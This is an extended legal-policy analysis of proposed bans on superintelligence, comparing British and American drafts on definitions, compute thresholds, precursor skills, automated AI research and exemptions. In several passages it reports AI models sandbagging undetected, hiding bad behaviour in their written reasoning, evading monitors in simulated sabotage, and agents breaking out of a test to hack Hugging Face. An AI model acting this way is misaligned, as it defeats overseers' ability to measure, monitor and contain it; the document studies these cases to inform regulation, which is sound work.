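Under section 3 of ControlAI's British draft, a system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security through its power to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition does not compare the system with people.

This definition has the advantage of needing no list of domains or panel of human test-takers. It also directly addresses the danger that Browne describes, a system that could strip a state of its sovereignty. A model that wrote better poetry and proofs than anyone alive would remain lawful as long as it posed no threat to the authorities.

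But the definition has little to do with intelligence. It does not require generality, so a system that could only break into military networks would qualify. Read literally, it might also cover a swarm of autonomous drones able to defeat British troops, even if the British army had ordered the drones. The verbs also vary a lot in strength. "Neutralise" suggests defeating an army, whereas a gang that uses AI to stay ahead of detectives could be said to "circumvent" the police. The requirement of serious damage to national security would presumably exclude the gang, but then the definition would depend mostly on that one phrase.

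The test also depends on how well the state defends itself. A model might count as superintelligent in January but not in June because the government had repaired its networks, even though the developer had done nothing. That is defensible if the aim is to protect the country, but an engineer would find it very hard to know before training starts whether the project is legal.

Astra comes closer to this definition than its office-work scores suggest. OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. It is the first OpenAI model to reach that level. During testing it found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's browser. A prosecutor could argue that a system with these skills could disable the computers that the police and intelligence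 services depend on.

The defence would answer that breaking into a browser falls far short of making a government ineffective, and that OpenAI restricts the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. It is unclear whether that restriction matters in law, because the British definition does not distinguish between a model with its safeguards on and the same model with them off. A court could find that the model meets the definition if it looked only at the underlying capability, but not if it looked at the public product. The defence probably has the better case for now, though that case would have been easier to make before the summer of 2026.

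### Several traits at once

The physicist Anthony Aguirre considers AI systems most dangerous when they combine high autonomy, great generality and very high capability. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he contrasts them with systems that lack one of the three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, a limited personal assistant can be general and autonomous but weak, and a very capable general system that only answers questions is passive.

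Requiring all three properties exempts most useful AI and gives companies a reason to leave one out. S. 2938 similarly covers only systems that have, or could easily be given, every characteristic in its definition. Besides the comparison with people, the definition requires that the AI can operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" and that it might be able to modify itself in ways that get round human control.

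With a definition of this kind, the argument in court will be about the system's weakest trait, which for Astra is autonomy. Astra is plainly general, and its results in mathematics and hacking are very high. Once it has a goal, it can fill in forms, troubleshoot software and build a website largely on its own. But 40 minutes on a computer task may not be a "long stretch", and on AutomationBench it failed more often than it succeeded. Aguirre's terms include no figure for how much of each property counts as "high", so two honest experts could disagree.

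The self-modification trait in S. 2938 is even harder to apply because its drafters hedged it twice. The AI need only "potentially" have the capacity, and the changes need only be ones that "could plausibly" circumvent control. OpenAI's test results are mixed. According to ynet, in tests with the production safeguards off, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its assigned target in 48% of cases, and Astra never did. But Astra was better than its predecessors at hiding signs of bad behaviour in its written reasoning, and it sometimes escaped detection in simulated sabotage. None of these results show a system modifying itself, but someone who reads "could plausibly" broadly might consider them enough.

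Autonomy also depends partly on product design. A company can make a model ask for approval at every step, but a customer can often write a short program that approves everything, turning a passive system into an autonomous one without further training. Any ban based on three traits would need something like the "easily modified" clause to deal with this, and that clause would cover many of the systems the three traits were meant to exclude.

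Aguirre thinks that definitions of prohibited development should be as crisp as possible, and he accepts that people will never all agree on whether AGI exists. For the hard limit he relies on caps on compute rather than his three traits. He uses the traits to determine who faces the strictest liability, which a developer can escape by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or sufficiently controllable. This division is sensible because an imprecise standard does less harm in a civil case, where the company has to make its case, than in a criminal trial, where the state has to prove guilt.

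### What a prosecutor would have to prove

To prove the completed offence of developing superintelligence under the American bill, the prosecution would have to show that the defendant developed the system, that the system meets the definition, and that the defendant had the required state of mind. The last may be the easiest to prove because, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

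There would rarely be proof that a system meets the definition before the system exists. Before training, there are only plans and forecasts. Engineers can test partly finished versions during training, but convincing results come only at the end or after release. At present, the state may not see those results in time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, points out that the American pre-release review is voluntary and that Europe has none.

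Models can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes do this without its monitoring systems detecting it. A low score therefore does not prove that a model lacks an ability, though a high score does prove that it has one. This favours the defence in a criminal trial, because the state needs a high score to prove the ability. It creates the opposite problem under Aguirre's liability scheme, where a company might sincerely present a low score as evidence that its system was weak.

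Violations of the "easily modified" clause would be difficult to prove. The most persuasive way to show that someone could easily turn a model into a superintelligence would be to do it, but then the state's laboratory would have created the forbidden system. Prosecutors would have to rely on expert opinion or on modifications of smaller models.

Both bills try to apply before a system is finished. Sanders and Casar would also punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibition, so a company's plans might be enough. The definition would still matter, because prosecutors would normally have to show what the defendants were trying to build. A plan to "build superintelligence" would help, but only if it used the word in roughly the same sense as the statute.

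The British draft goes further. It would make it an offence to act with reckless disregard for the risk of developing superintelligence, even if no superintelligence is ever built. A prosecutor would have to prove that there was a substantial risk the work could produce such a system, and that the developer ignored the risk or carried on where a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped. The court would look at warnings and test results that the developer failed to act on. Most of this evidence would therefore come from the company's own files, and it could exist months before training ends.

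The drafters partly dealt with the possibility that this would reward a company for not testing its models, since failing to give "due consideration" to the risk is itself reckless. They also included a presumption that the risk was substantial if the work materially improved certain listed skills, such as hacking, so a prosecutor might establish the risk without much argument over section 3. No such presumption applies to the separate offence of deploying or operating a superintelligent system. The state would have to prove that the model, as it stands, could seriously damage national security by overcoming the authorities. Nobody can safely test that on a real government, so the evidence would consist of simulations, intelligence assessments and conflicting expert testimony.

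### Hernandez's objection

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who moved into AI safety research, thinks it is a mistake to define the forbidden system by its danger. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (Hernandez, 2025) criticises proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. She argues that a rule referring only to the final outcome cannot apply until that outcome has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. She thinks the law should instead name the particular capabilities that make the outcome possible, precisely enough to hold a developer liable whatever it intended.

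Her objection goes too far as a point of logic, because a ban on systems that *could* cause extinction applies before anyone dies, as does the British test of what a system "can" do to national security. The objection is stronger as a point about evidence. If the only convincing proof that a system could overthrow a government is that it has done so, the ban will be useless in practice. The second part of the American definition, on disempowering humanity, is particularly open to this objection.

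Hernandez also answers another writer, TsviBT, who had asked why fuzzy definitions of AGI should matter when the law uses fuzzy definitions all the time. She replies that society can absorb a mistaken verdict about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but could not absorb a mistake about AGI. She expected a ban to rely on fines, as the EU's AI Act does. She thought companies would then stay just inside the letter of the law while defeating most of its purpose, as multinationals do with tax.

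The best reply is that the law often prohibits things because they can do harm, before they have done any. Britain's Firearms Act of 1968 controlled "lethal" barrelled weapons. The police did not have to wait for a death, because an examiner could fire the gun and measure the result. The word "lethal" was useful for almost fifty years without a figure attached. Parliament added one in 2017, a muzzle energy of more than one joule.

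Hernandez's own examples support this reply more than she acknowledges. She cites European data protection law, under which a company can be fined for poor security even if nobody has broken in. But that law requires "appropriate" security, which is a vague standard. Her tax example can support either side. Advisers can plan right up to the line because tax law draws so many precise lines, and Britain responded in 2013 with a deliberately general rule against abusive schemes. A vague prohibition backed by a long prison sentence could deter a cautious company from approaching the boundary. Hernandez predicted that a ban would rest on fines, but both bills of 2026 provide for prison.

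This reply has limits. Nobody can safely test a system that might overthrow a government the way an examiner can fire a gun in a laboratory. A vague law also works best at deterring cautious people. A company may risk prosecution if it believes that it is a few months from an enormous prize and that a jury would struggle to understand the definition. Vagueness would also frighten off harmless projects, and courts might not accept it in a criminal statute.

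Hernandez prefers the model of nuclear arms control, which she describes as banning measurable things such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and not "whatever weapons might end humanity". But the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most countries to make "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" and defines neither. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the 8-kilogram figure, roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb, to plan its inspections. So the treaty combines a general prohibition with amounts that inspectors treat as cause for concern. A law on superintelligence could do the same, and the British draft tries to. But physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, and nobody has yet found a comparable quantity for superintelligence.

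## Where could the law draw a line before such a system exists?

The 8-kilogram figure is useful because a bomb-maker has to obtain the plutonium before building a bomb. A ban on superintelligence also needs a line that applies before the system is finished, because a finished system would be easy to copy and, if Browne is right about control, perhaps impossible to switch off. Both bills of 2026 therefore also address the compute that goes into a model, dangerous skills it might acquire before it reaches superintelligence, and research that would hand the development of AI over to AI.

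A legal line drawn before such a system exists always relies on a substitute for what legislators fear. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, call the resulting difficulty the governance misspecification problem. When a rule relies on something convenient to check, people can obey it while defeating its purpose, or break it while doing no harm. America's federal ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, had this problem. Besides naming certain models, it covered semi-automatic rifles that took a detachable magazine and had at least two listed features, such as a bayonet mount or a folding stock. Manufacturers removed the features and went on selling nearly the same rifles.

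### Compute

Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and they can estimate the total before training begins. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. Working out how to adjust the parameter costs about four more operations. So:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

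For a model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10^11) and 50 trillion training tokens (5 × 10^13), the estimated training compute is 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under a threshold of 10^26. The developer would cross that threshold at about 83 trillion tokens.

The developer chooses both numbers in advance, so a lawyer can tell an engineer whether the run is legal before it starts. This gives compute a large advantage over the definitions of superintelligence in either bill.

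Several laws and proposals already use a figure of this kind.

| Rule | Training compute | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk", with duties to test, report and secure the model |
| Sanders-Casar bill | 10^25 or more | Development pauses, and later requires a federal charter |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports, plus a published safety framework from the largest firms |
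| S. 2938 (Hawley-Blumenthal) | Above 10^26 | The developer must join a federal testing programme |
| Aguirre's proposal | Above 10^27 | Forbidden |

New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. The figure for the Sanders-Casar bill comes from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, cited in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). California's law would not cover the model in the example, European law would presume that it posed systemic risk, and developing it would be illegal during the American pause. The developer could still contest the European presumption, and the European Commission can change the figure that triggers it.

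The British draft sets no numerical limit on training compute. Section 4 requires ministers to list compute as a "precursor resource", but it uses the word to mean hardware capacity, not the number of operations used for a particular model. The draft uses hardware capacity mainly to decide which suppliers must keep records of their customers. A company would therefore not commit an offence merely because of how much compute it used to train a model.

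Aguirre would cap the running of AI as well as the training, at 10^20 FLOP per second. Running a model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token. The 200-billion-parameter model would need 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the cap would allow up to 250 million tokens a second. That is enough for five million copies running at once at 50 tokens a second, far more than the number of people who do AI research. The cap would limit how fast a single enormous system could run, but it would do much less to limit many smaller ones, particularly if a company could describe them as separate systems.

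### Why a fixed number ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a system that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and a developer could then build it while staying well under the legal limit.

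Epoch estimates that OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which did better than the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a sixth of the GPT-4 estimate and below every threshold in the table.

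V3 also shows why a statute has to specify what it counts. The model has 671 billion parameters but activates only a small fraction of them for any one token. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly suggest that DeepSeek had crossed the European line. The statute also has to specify whether it counts the second stage of training, because the six-operation estimate leaves out the compute a model uses there to produce millions of attempts at problems. California's law counts later training towards the total, which closes the most obvious gap, but a developer can also use little compute to train a small model on the answers of a large one. It is harder to decide whether the compute used to train the large model should count, especially if another company built it.

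The pace may have quickened since Epoch's estimate. According to Reason, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some of that improvement comes from using more hardware. But if the doubling in speed came entirely from better methods, the compute needed for a given ability would halve every four months. In just over a year, a developer could reach the ability that a compute threshold was meant to cover with a tenth of the compute.

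Legislators can respond by lowering the threshold, and some proposals start with a low one. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP. However, each reduction covers more companies and universities whose models are harmless, and even more of them will exceed the threshold as chips get cheaper. A compute threshold therefore seems better suited to deciding whom an authority should examine than whom a court should imprison. If it must serve as a ban, someone needs the power to revise it more often than legislatures usually revise statutes.

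### Dangerous skills

Restrictions on what a model can do avoid this problem, because it no longer matters how efficiently the developer got there. Section 5 of ControlAI's British draft lists four "precursor skills":

- breaking into computer systems and networks without authorisation;
- persuading or deceiving people into acts that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, excluding acts of expression that human rights law protects;
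- obtaining enough money, credit or revenue to pay for infrastructure, services or staff;
- designing, making, modifying or procuring technology that poses a substantial risk to the public, including biological and nuclear weapons and robots or vehicles able to cause physical harm.

A skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently". People may be involved only nominally, or by supplying resources and carrying out the system's instructions. A model that designed a pathogen and talked a laboratory worker through each step would therefore have the fourth skill.

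The thresholds vary widely. Hardly anyone would object to drawing a line at nuclear weapons. But the third skill is defined without a minimum amount of money, so an AI agent that sells T-shirts online and pays its own hosting bill arguably has it already.

The British draft forbids people to improve these skills in a model, but it doesn't forbid a model to have them. Under section 7, work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a listed skill counts as facilitating the development of superintelligence, for which an individual could get life in prison. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase. The draft sets no minimum level of skill, so a security firm that trained a small, mediocre model to find holes in its clients' networks could commit the offence, even though the model would be far from superintelligent.

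Section 13 would also require ministers to prescribe precautions. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the listed behaviour, and manage related abilities that might lead to a forbidden one. The last requirement is the most demanding. A model that can repair software can usually attack it too, so a developer who makes a model better at programming will probably also make it better at hacking. Read strictly, the rule would nearly stop developers from improving their models' programming. The draft softens this by requiring the burden of the precautions to be proportionate to the risk, but that limit does not apply to the more serious offence in section 7.

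Section 29 gives ministers a separate power to order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, and to renew the order. They must reasonably believe that a skill has reached or is approaching a level that poses a material risk to national security. The company need not have broken any rule, so the state could act on a dangerous model that somebody had built lawfully or by accident.

The American bill is simpler and harsher. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, including inside a company. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call reports three more: giving "uplift"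 to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

Some of these traits are common. In 2022 Meta built Cicero, a program that played the board game Diplomacy about as well as strong human players and sometimes misled its opponents. Cicero was not a step towards overthrowing anyone, but if "deceive humans" has no threshold of severity, the ban would cover it and probably every modern chatbot, since a user can ask one to bluff. "Modify its own functions" could mean rewriting its own weights or only editing a file of saved instructions, which many coding agents can do.

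The sponsors seem to expect that some offending systems could be repaired. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Sanders's Senate office, has the new department supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or subverting a shutdown command, but the "destruction" of superintelligence. So a company whose model has dangerous hacking skills might be able to retrain it rather than destroy it. But developers cannot reliably prove that retraining has removed a skill, because the right prompt might still bring it out.

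Such lines also depend on who does the testing, which is now mostly the companies. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, writes that OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in one of its models. The Financial Times then reported that the company had dismantled the team that judged whether models crossed such lines. A law could not safely rely on a company's own assessment if the company can reorganise the assessors at will.

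### Research that hands over the research

The third kind of line applies to what researchers are trying to achieve. Section 6 of the British draft restricts "accelerants", meaning objectives that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible if someone achieved them. Ministers could add to the list of accelerants, but it would have to include automated AI research. Section 14 makes it an offence to pursue that research intentionally, again with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

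Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains why this objective deserves special treatment. Once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, a company could run many times more of them than there are leading human researchers, and they could improve software without waiting for new chip factories. Each doubling in software efficiency would let the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but each further improvement would be harder to find. Progress would speed up if doubling the cumulative research effort more than doubled efficiency, and slow down if it less than doubled efficiency.

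Nobody knows which of these would happen, but a compute threshold would be nearly useless in the first case, because developers would keep producing much better systems that stay below it. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, forecasts in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that AI will make AI progress much faster within the next year or two. Someone who shares that view has good reason to want the research restricted even if every other legal limit fails.

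Section 6 covers the use of AI in a laboratory only if the aim is for AI systems to do a substantial part of the research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it decides or materially influences the goals, designs or methods, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. Under this section, an engineer may ask a model to write code for an experiment she has planned, but a company may not set out to have a model choose the experiments, run them and build its own successor.

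The second part of the test leaves a large gap. A company could hire someone to approve a plan at the start of every stage, and the approval might count even if that person had read only two of the plan's 400 pages. Human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count under the rule on skills, but the rule on research has no such exclusion. Adding one would be easy, though a court would still have to decide how much an approver has to understand.

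In other respects section 6 is very broad. It covers research on any AI system, however weak, and the design of specialised chips. For years, engineers have used programs that try out thousands of model designs and keep the best, often for modest purposes such as predicting demand for electricity. Read literally, the section could make this routine practice a serious crime, because nobody approves each design in advance. A minimum size or capability for the system under development would exempt most such cases.

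Evidence would be easier to find for this offence than for most of the others. A prosecutor would need to prove only what a model's developers were trying to do, not what the model can do, and companies tend to be open about their aims. In October 2025 Sam Altman said publicly that OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Under a law like the British draft, a company would presumably stop making such announcements, but it would still need budgets, hiring plans and instructions to staff, which could show what it was trying to build.

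American politicians have begun to consider a separate bill on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Casar told reporters in September that his existing bill targets RSI, Common Dreams reported. On 6 November, the day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI". He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on RSI should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to his existing bill. But *Reason* magazine found that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so the skinny bill would have to be written almost from scratch.

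Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a narrower limit. He wants at least a temporary ban on AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. If "without human input" means none at all, any company could comply by keeping one employee involved. The American precursor clause is too broad, because it applies to any system that can automate AI research, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The British version, with a stricter rule on approvals, looks like the best starting point of the three.

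### What today's models already do

By June 2025 Epoch had identified more than 30 models trained with more compute than the lower line of 10^25 FLOP. It estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released the following month, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half of Aguirre's cap. Another company may well have passed the cap since.

The evidence on hacking is clearer. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face's systems without anyone directing them. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, but section 5 makes no exception for skills that safeguards normally suppress. Those models plainly have the first British skill and the corresponding American trait.

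The answer for AI research is less clear. METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research and development. If AI accounts for more than half of the increase from an earlier pace of 1 to the present pace of 2, progress without it would be running at less than 1.5, so AI has raised the pace by at least a third and perhaps doubled it. Jurors might reasonably disagree about whether that is "greatly" accelerating research. Reason argues that the prosecution could avoid the question because "automate" has no such qualifier. But "automate" could mean doing all of the work or only some of it. METR's figure settles very little under the British test, which depends on whether Anthropic's staff approve each stage.

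Reason concludes that the American bill would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories build today. This seems right, and much of the evidence comes from the sponsors. Their press release, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, states that models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. In it, Casar also promises that the bill would "immediately halt" other dangerous capabilities, including AI that replaces humans in developing new AI. The sponsors therefore evidently meant to ban some current systems. Critics can still fairly complain about the title, since readers of "Ban Artificial Superintelligence" would not expect the act to cover a product already on sale.

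Whether the aim is sensible depends on the trait. After the Hugging Face break-in, a legislator can make a serious case for banning AI systems that are highly capable of hacking autonomously, but there is no comparable case for banning every system that can deceive a person. If nearly every chatbot breaks a rule, prosecutors can choose whom to charge, and companies learn nothing about which systems are dangerous. The ban on possession makes this worse because it would also cover anyone who had downloaded an open model with a listed trait.

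Supporters could reply that a line safely above today's models might not leave enough warning. When OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, the model already existed. A law that applied only once someone had proved that ability would have come too late to prevent the model's creation. Warning signs may also become harder to read. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes research by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, suggesting that more capable models could cheat on tasks in ways that are harder to detect.

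The British draft would keep that margin without making existing models illegal. It restricts improvement, so a company could generally keep selling its current model but could not set out to make the next one better at hacking. Ministers could use section 29 if a current model turned out to be too dangerous. The law would still be severe, and with the spill-over rule it might stop most progress in programming. But it would suit someone who thinks present systems are tolerable and their successors may not be. The American list makes sense only for someone who thinks some present systems should already be off the market.

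## Should important purposes be exempt?

Strict rules on precursors would stop some work that nearly everyone wants to continue, such as designing drugs and repairing software. The obvious remedy is an exception for good purposes. German administrative law distinguishes precisely between a licence and an exemption, and this distinction makes the proposals on AI easier to compare.

A licence is granted under a ban that reserves permission (*präventives Verbot mit Erlaubnisvorbehalt*). The legislature has no objection to the activity and forbids it only so that an official can check each case beforehand. Building a house is the textbook example. If the plans comply with the rules, a court can order the authority to grant a permit. Schreiber's *Das Regelungsmodell der Genehmigung im integrierten Umweltschutz* discusses this model with particular attention to the 1996 European directive on industrial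 pollution, which requires large factories to have a permit to operate.

In German law, an exemption belongs to a type of ban (*repressives Verbot mit Befreiungsvorbehalt*) that legislatures use for activities they consider undesirable in themselves. LSD is banned this way. The federal drug authority may license it only exceptionally, for scientific purposes or others in the public interest. If the authority refuses a license, a court will usually check only whether the authority used its discretion properly.

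The choice matters most when nobody knows whether a project is dangerous. An authority will tend to approve such a project if it has to justify every refusal, and to reject it if it has to justify every exception. That uncertainty would be normal with AI, because developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

### Where the proposals fall

ControlAI's draft British law provides for neither permits nor exemptions. Under section 7(3), people charged with intentionally developing superintelligence cannot defend themselves by showing that they intended "benefits of any kind", that they followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was an adjunct to other research. A company that built a superintelligence to cure dementia would be guilty even if the work was an offshoot of its brain research and followed the industry's best safety code.

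Section 7(3) does not apply to the reckless version of the offence, so a developer's purpose might matter there. The prosecution would have to show that a reasonable person would not have taken the risk, and whether a risk is reasonable usually depends partly on what the person hoped to achieve. For example, a surgeon may take risks with someone's life that a street racer may not. But the court need not give a developer credit for extra precautions, such as a very secure bunker, that were designed to manage a superintelligence once it existed rather than to prevent one.

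The ban also binds the Crown, meaning the government, including the armed forces and intelligence services. British courts normally presume that an Act does not bind the Crown unless Parliament makes clear that it does. The draft makes this clear for the parts on superintelligence and precursors, but not for Part 4, which contains the penalties and inspection powers. The Ministry of Defence could therefore argue that it must obey the ban but need not admit inspectors.

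A smaller problem is that section 25 lets an inspector operate a suspect system to test it, while section 9 makes it a crime to operate a superintelligence. A court would probably find a way to protect the inspector, but the drafters should add an express exemption, because even the strictest ban has to let someone check whether a system breaks it.

The American bill treats superintelligence and other advanced AI differently. Its sponsors' summaries list no purpose for which anyone may build superintelligence. Their phrase "no person or entity" leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers the Pentagon, because American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government. For other advanced AI, the bill begins with a moratorium. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune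 a covered system during the pause, or deploy an unreleased one.

After the pause, a company with a charter could resume development by submitting its plans, and it would need final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the new department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or rendered inoperative. The approval step would amount to permission in the German sense only if the department had to approve any system that met its rules. If it could refuse such a system, it could turn the licensing scheme into a ban. Reason reports that any system displaying a precursor trait would be prohibited outright, so the approval route would not be open to it. The Trump administration objects even to licensing, and its Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release.

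ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a more detailed licensing system for the United States, in which an independent agency would issue three licences. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP, and data centres would need another if they could perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second. The two thresholds are reasonably consistent, since a data centre just under its limit would take about 10^25 / 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to reach the training threshold.

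Purpose matters mainly for the application licence. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would declare the product's purpose and the sector that would use it. The product would be banned unless approved, but approval would be automatic if it was much like one already approved. The agency would also prohibit some kinds of AI regardless of their declared purpose, including AI that surpasses human intelligence "in general tasks" and AI that improves other AI.

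An earlier proposal is closer to dispensation. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving a single multinational body the sole right to develop advanced AI, while its member states ban everyone else from training models above a suggested threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging and fraud detection would not be restricted. MAGIC would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and move on to more capable models only if it could prove the first ones safe. Because the exemption belongs to an institution rather than a purpose, MAGIC could eventually work on anything its members agreed to. The British draft from Miotti's group, ControlAI, includes no such body.

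### When an exemption makes sense

A tonne of CFCs does the same damage to the ozone layer whether it is made for inhalers or for refrigerators. Exempting inhalers was still sensible, because the damage grows with the amount and inhalers needed little. But if Browne is right that superintelligence is dangerous no matter who runs it, a single system would be enough to cause the disaster, and a good purpose would not make it safer.

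A good purpose could still outweigh the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that running one exempt system has a 1% chance of killing everyone, or about 8.3 billion people. The expected loss is 83 million lives. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so a system that ended all cancer deaths would have to do so more than eight years sooner than lawful research to save as many lives as the expected loss. If the risk were 0.01%, one month sooner would be enough.

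This leaves out future generations, who would never exist, and any other benefits of the system, and nobody knows the real probability. But curing cancer is equally important in both versions, and only the size of the risk changes the answer. A worthy purpose is not evidence that the risk is tiny. If officials had good evidence that it was, they would have a reason to relax the ban for everyone, not only for oncologists.

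Each exemption also adds to the total risk. Ten exempt projects, each with an independent 1% risk, have a combined risk of 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. An authority that judged each application separately could approve ten defensible projects whose combined risk it would have refused at the start.

If the harm comes from use or ownership, an exemption is much easier to defend, because conditions can reduce that harm. The authority can limit who has access, keep the model's weights on secure premises, record every request and forbid resale. These conditions would not address Metzinger's worry about machines that suffer, because licensing a system's owner does not relieve the system's distress.

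These conditions work well for a narrow tool. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed a drug-design program to select for toxic molecules instead of harmless ones. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates that it predicted to be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The same software can therefore serve medicine or chemical warfare. But a chemist has to run it and somebody still has to make the molecule, so controlling the users deals with most of the danger.

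To be more useful than existing tools, a general system built for medicine would presumably have to read the scientific literature, write software, plan experiments and perhaps order supplies. Those are also most of the abilities it would need to attack a network or make a pathogen. Nothing in the model's weights would confine it to the medical purpose stated in the application. In July, OpenAI's agents had the very narrow purpose of passing a test, and they broke into another company while pursuing it.

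ControlAI's brief deals with one version of this problem, in which a company builds a dangerous general model and then seeks approval only for a harmless use in a single sector. The brief would have the agency license the model as well as its applications, so that the company could not avoid scrutiny of the model. This is a good way to deal with an evasive applicant, but it doesn't help if someone steals the weights or if the model acts outside its instructions.

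### Medicine and science

The best argument for a medical exemption from the ban on superintelligence is that narrow tools may not be enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that very rapid, AI-driven progress could lead to medical advances that "drastically extend our healthy lifespans". Nobody expects a narrow tool like AlphaFold to do that. If those gains require a system that can direct a whole research programme, then exempting only narrow tools gives up the largest benefit, and people who die waiting for it have a serious complaint against the policy.

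But an exemption that large would allow the projects that the ban is meant to stop. Dario Amodei suggested in 2024 that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He may well be sincere, and his company, Anthropic, would be an obvious applicant, as would OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An authority could not separate these companies from medical researchers, because they would be doing medical research too.

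Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC start with narrow scientific systems, including a search for cures, and turn to general ones only afterward. The case for a general system would weaken if narrow ones delivered most of the medical benefit. Otherwise, the authority would at least know which medical needs remained unmet.

The argument for exempting medicine from the precursor rules is stronger. The 2022 drug-design program plainly has a trait that the American version lists, giving "uplift" to the design of chemical weapons. The British draft is better here because it lists only the ability to do such things independently, which a program directed by chemists does not have.

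The American pause could also apply to hospitals. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. According to The Standard's account of the pause, a hospital that fine-tuned it to summarise patients' notes would be modifying a covered system. The summary that Sanders and Casar published mentions no exception for work of this kind. An exception would do little harm here, because the model is already public and the hospital would add hardly any capability. It should cover adapting an existing model for a declared use but not training a new one, because many companies would otherwise claim a medical purpose to qualify.

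### Safety research

Safety researchers have a better claim to an exemption than doctors, because the first premise of Browne's case for a ban is that no one yet knows how to control a superintelligence. A law that stopped anyone from finding out would keep that premise true indefinitely.

Safety work caused several of the accidents of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that safety findings could also be misused. Researchers might make AI safer by getting the same ability out of a smaller "black box", a model whose inner workings nobody understands. If that technique leaked, someone could use it to make the largest models far more powerful. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member countries.

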